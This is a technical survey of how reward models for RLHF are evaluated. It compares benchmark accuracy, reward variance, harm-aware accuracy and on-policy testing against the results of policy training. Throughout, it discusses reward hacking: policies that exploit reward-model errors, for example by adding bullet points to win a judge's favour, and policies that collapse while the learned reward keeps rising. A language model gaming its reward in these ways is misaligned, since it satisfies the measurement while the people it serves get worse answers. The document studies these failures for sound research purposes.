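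The experiments used five reward models, each trained on a different mixture of comparisons. Some of the response pairs came from the policy, the language model Pythia-2.8B, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from other models. The reward model ArmoRM served as the true reward. The experiments also included an artificial reward that ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but compressed the differences between their scores. All the rewards were put on a common scale.

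| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, some learned rewards even worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain.

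The negative correlations come largely from the artificial reward, which is designed to do badly despite its perfect accuracy. Among the five trained reward models, accuracy on the policy's responses falls as variance falls, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It is still evidence against testing on other models' responses. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's responses worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking. Selecting by accuracy on UltraFeedback alone would have favoured the reward model trained without any policy pairs.

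*Chasing the Tail* (2025) gives related evidence about training data. It fitted one reward model to the policy's own responses and another to responses from a much stronger model, then trained a policy with each. The win rate was 26.8% with the first reward model and 22.4% with the second. Combining the two sets of responses raised the win rate to 30.7% but didn't improve the score on a medical benchmark.

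A policy trained on the compressed, low-variance reward improves and would keep improving with more training, whereas a policy trained on a reward that ranks outputs incorrectly eventually gets worse. Compression doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between language models.

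### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, extend this analysis from overall variance to individual errors. In their simplest setting there is one prompt, and each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, which determines its probability. During policy-gradient training, the logit of response y changes at the rate

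π(y) × (r(y) − average reward of the policy).

Training therefore favours responses that score above average and are already likely. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 0.05, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 0.5, and the remaining responses have reward −1. The average reward is then 0, and the best response's logit grows at a rate of 0.05 while the mediocre one's grows at 0.4, so training concentrates on the mediocre response. Once the policy produces it almost every time, the updates become tiny and training stalls.

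If the learned reward wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average reward drops to −0.9 and only the best response is above it, so training shifts probability directly to the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best response is rare enough at the start. If the model represents the mediocre and best responses as similar, the mediocre one doesn't necessarily slow training.

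They use this reasoning to sort errors by their effect on training:

| Response | Error in its learned reward | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Any but the best | Wrong, but below the initial policy's average score | Benign: the response generally gains no probability |
| Very unlikely under the initial policy | Any | Benign: it hardly affects training |
| Mediocre, and likelier than the best | Too low | Beneficial: training doesn't stall there |
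| Bad | Higher than the best response's score | Harmful: it can cause reward hacking |
| Bad, and likelier than the best | Between the average and the best response's score | Harmful: training can stall there |

The claim about unlikely responses is compatible with exponential reweighting, which can multiply a rare response's probability by thousands, because the two results describe different stages of training. Shang and colleagues' theorem covers training of a fixed length, and the probability it allows shrinks exponentially as that length grows. In the four-outcome task, the logit of the good outcome B at first grows about 86 times as fast as that of X, so a short run ends near B. The KL-penalized optimum is the policy reached when training succeeds completely, and for small β that policy favors X, so whether the error on X is benign depends on when training stops.

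A separate experiment with rule-based rewards supports the idea of stalling. Shang and colleagues trained a small model to satisfy two constraints in each response. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for satisfying either one could lead the model to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that satisfied both could teach the model both, but in the main experiment this worked in only half of the runs.

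### Harm-aware accuracy

Ranking accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware accuracy that forgives mistakes among responses that training will push down anyway. It counts a comparison as correct if

r̂(rejected) < max( r̂(preferred), V̄ ),

where V̄ is the average learned reward of ten responses sampled from the initial policy for the same prompt. With several rejected responses, the one with the highest score has to pass. Suppose V̄ is 3 and the preferred response scores 1. A rejected response that scores 2 no longer counts as a mistake, but one that scores 4 does.

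They also tried weighting each comparison by how likely the initial policy is to produce its responses, since errors on unlikely responses should matter less. This brings the test distribution closer to the policy's without new labels.

To compare these measures, they trained each of four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, three times on each of 13 public reward models. ArmoRM again served as the true reward, and the prompts came from UltraFeedback. Their published results for each reward model give the following approximate rank correlations between each measure and the gain in true reward.

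| Initial model | Accuracy | Accuracy, weighted | Harm-aware | Harm-aware, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Shang and colleagues report that all correlations were below 0.4 (the highest entry in the table is rounded up) and that some were negative. Harm-aware accuracy usually did better than plain accuracy. For both Llama models, choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy gave the best of the 13 results, while choosing by plain accuracy lost 26% of the possible gain for the larger model and 18% for the smaller. For OLMo, choosing by harm-aware accuracy gave a worse result than choosing by plain accuracy. Weighting by probability helped in some cases and hurt in others.

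With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The table is therefore weak evidence for ranking the four measures, though Shang and colleagues found similar trends with another dataset, another true reward and a GPT model as judge. The table is better evidence that none of the four predicts well. Accuracy on prompts from a public benchmark was an even worse predictor.

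The results for individual reward models reveal more than the correlations. Gains are comparable only within a column.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Gain, Llama-3B | Gain, Llama-1B | Gain, OLMo | Gain, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias-8B | 86.4% | 0.278 | 0.376 | 0.236 | 2.187 |
| GRM-3B | 85.0% | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.218 | 2.257 |
| Skywork-Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 0.281 | 0.389 | 0.226 | 2.214 |
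| InternLM2-1.8B | 82.8% | 0.220 | −1.945 | 0.281 | −0.969 |
| Gemma-2B | 77.8% | 0.329 | 0.403 | 0.275 | 2.011 |

InternLM2 was the best of the 13 reward models for OLMo and the worst for the other three language models. Training with it left the smaller Llama and Qwen much worse than before. The GPT judge preferred the trained Llama-1B to the original in only 0.9% of comparisons, so this failure isn't specific to ArmoRM. A test that ignores the policy has to rate InternLM2 the same in all four cases, so it must be wrong in some of them.

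Harm-aware accuracy does depend on the policy, but it did not detect this failure either. InternLM2 scored 85.0% for Llama-1B, where training collapsed, and 85.4% for OLMo, where it did best. Skywork-Qwen3-8B also scored 85.0% for Llama-1B but produced a clear improvement.

### Testing on the policy's distribution

Weighting UltraFeedback responses by the policy's probabilities is a much weaker test than one on the policy's own distribution, because a response that isn't in the dataset gets no weight however often the policy produces it. The poor results from this weighting are therefore only weak evidence against using the policy's own distribution.

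The weights also differ very little between responses. Shang and colleagues use the average probability per token (a word or part of a word) to keep the weights numerically stable and avoid penalizing long responses. Suppose two responses of 200 tokens have average token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. The policy is about 10¹⁹ times as likely to write the first response, but the first response's weight is only 1.25 times as large. Using the true probabilities wouldn't work either, because a handful of responses would get nearly all the weight.

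The weights and V̄ both describe the policy before training, but Llama-1B collapsed during training. The experiments by Wen and colleagues have the same limitation. Together, these experiments show that moving a test closer to the initial policy does not reliably improve it. They provide little evidence about testing on the optimized policy's responses, which would have exposed the collapse immediately.

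An evaluator could get closer to those responses without training by sampling many responses from the initial policy and having people compare the ones that the reward model scores highest. This use of best-of-n sampling finds overestimates among responses that the initial policy produces at least once in a few thousand samples. It misses rarer ones, which long training with a weak KL penalty may still reach. It also can't reveal low variance in the reward model's scores. To detect that, the evaluator has to look at the spread of scores over ordinary samples.

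### What a simulated true reward leaves out

The simulation treats one reward model as the true reward, so that model is right by definition. But it is a neural network trained on human preferences, often on data similar to the other reward models' data. If all of them overrate long or confident answers, a policy that exploits this weakness appears to improve. Gao and colleagues warn that such correlations between reward models might keep their results from applying to human judges. The simulation also leaves out any gap between what annotators choose and what they want.

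The opposite mistake is also possible. Developers didn't train the 13 public reward models to imitate ArmoRM, so some of their "errors" are just disagreements with ArmoRM, which may itself be wrong. When Shang and colleagues repeated the Llama-1B experiment with a reward model from the Skywork family as the true reward, the five other Skywork models took the top five places. With ArmoRM as the true reward, four reward models from other developers had done better than any of those five. Results varied a lot between runs, but the pattern suggests that reward models rank higher when they are related to the simulated true reward.

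Strong optimization makes this problem worse. The model standing in for the true reward matters most on unusual responses, far from its training data, where its scores are least reliable. Judging the trained policies with an unrelated model, as Shang and colleagues did, catches some of these mistakes, but only people can catch the ones that the judge shares.

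## Reward-model benchmarks compared with the results of training

Developers who need a reward model usually start with a public benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and responses labeled to show which responses are better. Most of the responses come from language models other than the one the developer plans to train, so a benchmark is a kind of coverage distribution. To test whether benchmark scores predict how well reward models work in practice, researchers use many reward models and measure the results. They often choose tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, so they don't need a simulated true reward.

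### RewardBench 2 and best-of-n

*RewardBench 2*, released in June 2025, has 1,865 prompts, and about 70% of them are questions from real users that earlier benchmarks didn't contain. The responses come from 20 language models and from human writers. In five of its six categories, a reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The sixth category has prompts with several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. In this category, the scores should also differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right ones.

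To test the benchmark, 113 reward models were each used to choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on seven sets of tasks. The reward models' average benchmark scores and average task results had a Pearson correlation of 0.87. The factuality category predicted the results best, and the mathematics category was especially good at predicting results in mathematics and coding.

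This is strong evidence for best-of-16 with that language model, but two choices favour a high correlation. The reward models vary widely in quality, which makes any real relationship easier to see, and the benchmark's builders deliberately chose a fairly weak language model. When stronger models wrote the 16 responses, more of them were correct, so it mattered less which one the reward model picked. Results on different tasks then hardly correlated even with each other. The benchmark is therefore likely to predict less for a developer with a strong model.

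### The same benchmark and reinforcement learning

*RewardBench 2* also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO on 17 of the reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks. Before PPO, the model scored 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Match the policy, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
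| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Lineage here is a narrower category than model family. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a Llama base model, but different developers trained them further in different ways. The three reward models in the last row started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, and the others started from versions of Tulu 3.

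The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, also had the best result in best-of-16, but PPO with it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. PPO with a reward model that scored 49.8 improved it by 6.1 points. Among the nine good matches, the benchmark score made almost no difference to the result. The benchmark can therefore be used to identify very poor reward models, but a developer who chose the model with the highest score would have got one of the worst PPO results.

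Best-of-16 used the same policy, so the Llama-based reward models can evidently rank its ordinary responses well. Problems appeared only when training changed the policy. The policy may have moved to responses that the reward models score incorrectly, or their scores may have guided training poorly, as the low-variance rewards in the last section did. The scale of the scores may also matter, because the same KL coefficient restrains the policy less when the reward model's scores vary more. The builders repeated these runs with a lower coefficient, 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap remained. This makes an unlucky choice of coefficient a less likely cause, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is right.

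The PPO results also leave out some failures, because the builders report the best checkpoint from each set of runs. If a policy improved and then collapsed, the results show only the improvement. This reporting suits a developer who monitors training and stops in time, but it is too favourable for one who trains for a fixed number of steps.

They advise developers to train their own model with the data and settings used for a high-scoring reward model. This is sensible given the table, although the evidence comes from a single policy.

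### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. The first uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The second takes prompts from five standard tests of science, mathematics, coding, general knowledge and instruction following, and pairs correct responses with incorrect ones. *RewardBench 2* objects that developers often tune their models on those tests, so a reward model may do well on the second part because the prompts are familiar.

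Frick and colleagues designed the benchmark around the results of training. But Lai, Huang and colleagues point out in *R-Align* (2026) that the training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to a fixed set of comparisons. The reward model therefore doesn't have to score new responses as the policy changes, which is the task the Llama-based reward models failed at.

The 17 reward models trained for the PPO experiment also have scores on PPE, the original RewardBench, and RM-Bench, which tests whether style and length mislead a reward model. The correlations below come from the published figures, and "14 models" excludes the three deliberately poor ones.

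| Benchmark | Best-of-16, 14 models | PPO, all 17 models | PPO, 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2* | 0.65 | 0.72 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.88 | 0.89 | −0.29 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.85 | 0.78 | −0.72 |

PPE's human-preference votes were the best predictor in each column, but for PPO no benchmark was useful once the poor reward models were excluded. The reversal from 0.72 to −0.72 shows how much such a correlation depends on which reward models researchers include, since three very bad ones produce the positive figure and five mismatched ones produce the negative one. Neither figure predicts what a developer will find when choosing among several decent candidates. Among the nine well-matched reward models, *RewardBench 2* scores have a correlation of about −0.26 with PPO results, which differ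 by at most 1.2 points.

### Equal scores, opposite results

Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models, which are language models that write an assessment of two responses and then choose the better one. They used each reward model to train Qwen3-8B on prompts from Chatbot Arena. The first three rows of the table show how often each reward model chose correctly, and the next three show how many of the correct choices rested on a wrong reason.

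| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on *RewardBench 2*, split into pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE, human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Wrong reasons on HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Wrong reasons on *RewardBench 2* | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Wrong reasons on PPE | 36.9% | 62.4% |
| Trained policy | Improved | Collapsed |

The learned reward rose steadily in both runs. Only the regular checks on mathematics, science, coding and general tasks showed that one of the policies was getting worse.

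In an example from Lai and colleagues, someone writes that a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and uses bullet points, while the other is cold and clinical. A judge may prefer the first because of the bullet points. This choice is correct and gets full credit on the benchmark, but a policy trained on this judge can earn reward by adding bullet points to everything. This is the same causal confusion as in the simulated tasks, except that the judge writes down a reason that an evaluator can check.

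The researchers therefore count a verdict as correct only if the reason for it is also sound, and they call the resulting score fidelity. Fidelity's correlation with the policies' average results was 0.92 to 0.96 on the three benchmarks, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

Much of this contrast depends on one judge, the RRM baseline. The other six judges are built on Qwen3, and for those alone the published results give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity still has the higher correlations, but accuracy no longer looks useless. One of the six is also an exception. Training Qwen3-14B to give correct verdicts, without checking its reasons, lowered its fidelity on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the average result of the policy trained on it rose slightly, from 59.1 to 59.4.

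Another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote the reference reasons and also decided whether each judge's reason matched them. Lai and colleagues checked its decisions against human annotators, but a good reason that differs from the reference may still count as wrong. The reason a judge writes also may not be what determined its verdict.

A later comparison was more favorable to ordinary accuracy. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained four judges from the same language model, Gemma3-12B, by different methods, then used each judge to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps.

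| Judge's training method | Average accuracy, seven benchmarks | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge (initial policy) | – | 84.84 | 39.63 | 15.24 |
| Correct verdicts only | 67.44 | 83.73 | 40.54 | 19.19 |
| RC-GRPO | 66.60 | 83.55 | 40.21 | 18.87 |
| RM-NLHF | 67.21 | 84.10 | 40.43 | 19.74 |
| EnGRICH | 70.32 | 87.06 | 42.80 | 21.43 |

The most accurate judge produced the best policy on all three tests, and the least accurate produced the worst. But every judge except the most accurate one left the policy worse at following precise instructions, as measured by IFEval, than it was before training. Their benchmark averages did not predict this decline. The agreement between benchmark accuracy and training results is encouraging but could partly be luck, because the experiment used only four judges, one policy and a short training run. The judges also share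 a starting model, so the mismatch that ruined the ranking in the PPO experiment can't affect the ranking here.

### A benchmark for personal preferences

A response can be good in general but wrong for a particular user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,830 pairs of responses. Gemini-3-Flash wrote both responses in each pair, following the user's known requirements in one and avoiding them in the other.

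Human raters gave the preferred responses 4.84 to 4.93 out of 5 for meeting the user's requirements and the others 1.44 to 1.49. The pairs also differ in other ways. In the society and culture category, for example, the preferred responses scored 4.97 for general helpfulness and the others 4.30. A reward model that has no information about the user can therefore get some of the pairs right. By default, the reward models didn't receive the user's history. The best of them, Gemini-3-Flash itself, reached 75.9% in its best category.

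Ma and colleagues claim that their benchmark predicts the results of training better than earlier benchmarks do. They tested this with six reward models and one small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and used a larger language model to judge the results.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, best-of-16 | Rank correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM, personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
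| *Personalized RewardBench* | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The claim is true of these figures, but with only six reward models they are very weak evidence. If the benchmark had no connection with training, a rank correlation of 0.37 or more would occur about a quarter of the time. The correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to pass the usual test of significance. Ma and colleagues defend the rankings by showing that they measured each reward model's accuracy to within about three or four percentage points. That precision comes from having about a thousand pairs in each category and doesn't make up for the small number of reward models.

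They also judged the trained policies on the benchmark's own questions and user requirements, whereas the other two benchmarks concern different users and questions. The benchmark was therefore likely to have some advantage even if the method of writing the test responses made no difference. A developer whose users resemble those in the benchmark still has reason to prefer it, since a test on the intended task is usually better than a test on a different task.

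### Gains that disappear on other datasets

High held-out accuracy may also fail to carry over to other datasets. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others meant to measure the same quality, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness.

They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns from a dataset's own labels and then labels new pairs for a larger model to learn from. The aim is for the larger model to become more accurate than the small one. This imitates a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The small and large Llama models had 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the Qwen models had 1.7 and 8 billion.

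The table shows how many percentage points the large model gained over its teacher in some of these tests.

| Training data and method | Gain on the same dataset | Gain on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless, Qwen, plain training | +1.48 | +0.52 on RAIL |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen, ANCHOR | +0.33 | −2.61 on Anthropic Helpful |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen, ANCHOR | +0.33 | +4.69 on UltraFeedback |
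| HelpSteer3, Llama, SEAM | −15.67 | +9.95 on Anthropic Helpful |

ANCHOR, their own method, penalizes the large model for moving its internal representations too far from where they were before training. In SEAM, the large model proposes reasons for a label and the small model chooses the label. In the last row, a test on familiar data would reject a model that did much better than its teacher on other data. In the second and third rows, the same reward model passes or fails depending on which other dataset the evaluator picks.

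Le and colleagues suggest that training moves the large model towards features that are useful only in the source dataset. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, which is consistent with this explanation. But changing the dataset changes the annotators and their instructions as well as the prompts and responses, so the labels may follow a different standard of helpfulness. Some of the lost accuracy may come from this difference, since a reward model can't match both standards.

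A common measure can also exaggerate success. Researchers often take the gap in accuracy between the small teacher and a large model trained on the dataset's own labels, and report the share of it that weak-to-strong training closes. In one case this share was 1,537.5%, because the gap was tiny and a small gain in accuracy was many times larger. The same reward model fell 0.39 points below its teacher on another harmlessness dataset.

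These figures all measure agreement with the preference labels in the datasets. They are a reason not to trust a familiar test set, but they don't show which reward model would produce a better policy.

### Isolating the effect of the test responses

An experiment must change only the source of the test responses, and keep the prompts, labels, reward models and policies the same, to show that the choice of responses affects how well a benchmark predicts the results of training. Wen and colleagues came close when they replaced a benchmark's responses with samples from single models, and they found mostly small differences. The benchmark studies change several things at once. PPE and *RewardBench 2* differ in prompts, labels and number of responses per prompt, so any of these differences could explain the better results of PPE's human votes. Lai and colleagues kept the responses the same and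 changed how they counted a correct verdict, so their result supports using a better measure but doesn't show that a different distribution would help.

*RewardBench 2* varied the responses in its factuality category. Some incorrect responses contained errors that a language model had made naturally, and others came from models told to insert subtle errors. The natural errors were harder for reward models to detect. The paper also tested taking all four responses from one model instead of several. Scores on the different versions had correlations above 0.85, so these choices had little effect on which reward models scored highest. The experiment compares only accuracies, so it can't show which version best predicts the results of training.

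In another experiment, eight language models answered 977 prompts, and the builders compared how different reward models ranked the answers. Reward models tended to rank answers higher when they came from the language model they were built on or a closely related model. This bias can distort a benchmark that mixes responses from many models, which is one reason the builders used 20 models. The bias may do no harm in PPO, because adding the same bonus to all the policy's responses has no effect.

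### Tests on the current policy's responses

The most direct way to test a reward model on the responses a policy currently produces is to sample new ones during training and check how the reward model ranks them. The idea dates from early work on language-model assistants. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that their reward models were less reliable when comparing two high-scoring responses. A policy produces more of these responses as it trains, so the researchers collected new human comparisons of responses from improved policies and retrained the reward models on them.

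A reward model's accuracy on new samples can fall without the model getting worse. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people prefer the better of two responses 88% of the time if their true rewards differ by 2, but only 62% of the time if they differ by 0.5. If training makes all the responses good, the differences between them shrink, and even a perfect reward model's measured accuracy could fall from 88% to 62%. An evaluator should therefore also measure how often people agree with one another on the same pairs. If their agreement stays the same while the reward model's accuracy falls, the reward model is probably the cause.

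Several systems from 2026 use new policy samples to update the reward model automatically. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, did this for agents that operate a computer or play text-based games. A program checks whether the agent completed the task, which gives an outcome O of 1 or −1. The reward model also votes three times on each step, with 1 for useful and −1 for useless or mistaken. The reward for a step is

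R = O + average vote,

and a vote V earns the reward model R × V.

Suppose the agent succeeds and the three votes on a step are 1, 1 and −1. Their average is 1/3, so R is 4/3. The two positive votes receive 4/3 each and the negative vote receives −4/3. If the agent had failed, R would be −2/3, so the positive votes would receive −2/3 each and the negative vote would receive 2/3. Whenever the votes disagree, the outcome determines which of them training encourages.

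This gives the reward model a source of correction independent of its own judgments. But training uses only the differences between the votes on a step, so three identical votes provide no training signal, even if all three are wrong. The method also tends to penalize good steps in a failed run and reward bad steps in a successful one.

| | Computer tasks (OSWorld) | Text games (AlfWorld) |
|---|---|---|
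| Policy before training | 40.4% | 39.0% |
| Trained with a fixed reward model | 48.3% | 51.1% |
| Trained with an updated reward model | 49.6% | 55.6% |
| Reward model's accuracy on steps, before and after updating | 86.0% to 88.7% | 47.0% to 52.4% |

Updating the reward model helped in both settings, but the gain of 1.3 points on the computer tasks is weak evidence because it amounts to about three of the 230 test tasks. The gain in the text games is more convincing. Adjusting the difficulty of the tasks as well raised the policies to 52.1% and 60.2%. Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this improvement, which is that an agent that nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds gives the reward model examples of only one kind. The companion policy in HalfCheetah caused a similar problem when it became so good that the comparisons no longer included bad running.

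### When the reward model labels its own data

No program can check the answers to open-ended questions. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SAVE, a method in which the reward model labels the new responses itself. The model learns to predict the average score of the current policy's responses to each prompt. Responses that score clearly above this prediction become positive examples, and those clearly below it become negative ones. Training then pushes the two groups further apart.

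The method can make a reward model more consistent, but it can't detect mistakes that the model makes consistently. If the reward model overrates confident answers, the method puts those answers in the positive group, and training raises their scores further. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training the policy also finds responses on which the reward model's loss is high. But that loss is calculated from the reward model's own labels, so reducing it doesn't necessarily bring the scores closer to what people want.

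They measured the updated reward models on six fixed benchmarks, including *RewardBench 2* and both parts of PPE.

| Reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 76.0% |
| More training on fixed comparisons | 76.4% |
| SAVE, with samples from a policy that stays the same | 76.5% |
| SAVE, with samples from a policy in training | 77.3% |
| Same idea, with the actual average score as the dividing line | 68.6% |

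The third and fourth rows differ mainly in whether the policy changes, so they are better evidence about the effect of the samples' source than a correlation across unrelated reward models. The effect is 0.8 points with this policy, Qwen3-4B, and 0.3 points with a weaker one. Such self-labelling is fragile, since a seemingly small change in the dividing line lowered the reward model's score by more than seven points in the last row.

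The researchers also ran a form of the retraining test by training a new policy on the updated reward model. On Arena-Hard, where another language model judges the answers, the new policy won 33.9% of comparisons. The policy trained alongside the reward model won 33.5%, and a policy trained on the original reward model won 30.2%. Unlike in HalfCheetah, the new policy did at least as well as the one trained alongside the reward model. But the policy had won 31.9% before any of this training, so nearly half of the improvement from 30.2% to 33.9% comes from avoiding the damage caused by the original reward model.

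SAVE uses new samples for training, but the accuracies above come from fixed benchmarks, so they don't show how well the updated reward model ranks the final policy's responses. Measuring that requires labels for some of those responses from a source other than the reward model.

### What repeated testing costs

Those labels are the main expense. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 75% to 72% between two rounds, an evaluator needs about 3,400 comparisons in each round, or 34,000 over ten rounds. A fixed benchmark needs labels only once, and anyone can reuse them. Evaluators can label far fewer responses if they look only for large failures, since a collapse like the one with RRM-32B should still be obvious.

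Replacing people with a language model makes the labels cheaper, but that model may share the reward model's mistakes. In the computer tasks of *RLAnything*, the policy and the reward model start from the same language model, so they may well make the same mistakes. The labels used to measure the reward model's accuracy on steps come from a majority vote by a stronger model. Voting reduces random errors but not those the stronger model makes consistently. Where a program can check task outcomes, its labels are safer, provided the program is hard to fool.

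Accuracy on samples from one checkpoint also applies only to the policy at that point, since further training may lead the policy to produce responses that nobody has tested. Retesting is useful after the policy's behaviour has changed noticeably, for example when the KL divergence or the learned reward has risen a good deal since the last test. A rise in the learned reward is not reassuring by itself, because it rose for both of the policies that Lai and colleagues trained.

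Fixed benchmarks also go out of date, though more slowly. *RewardBench 2* reports that scores on the old and new versions of the benchmark were closely correlated for reward models its own team had trained, although the new scores were much lower. The correlation was weaker for other developers' reward models, and the paper suggests that those developers may have tuned their models to the old version.

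Old test sets are still worth keeping when the reward model changes, because an update that improves the model on new responses can make it worse on others. When Wang and colleagues ran SAVE with the weaker policy, the reward model's average accuracy rose from 76.0% to 76.7%, but its accuracy on PPE's human preferences fell from 68.4% to 67.5%.
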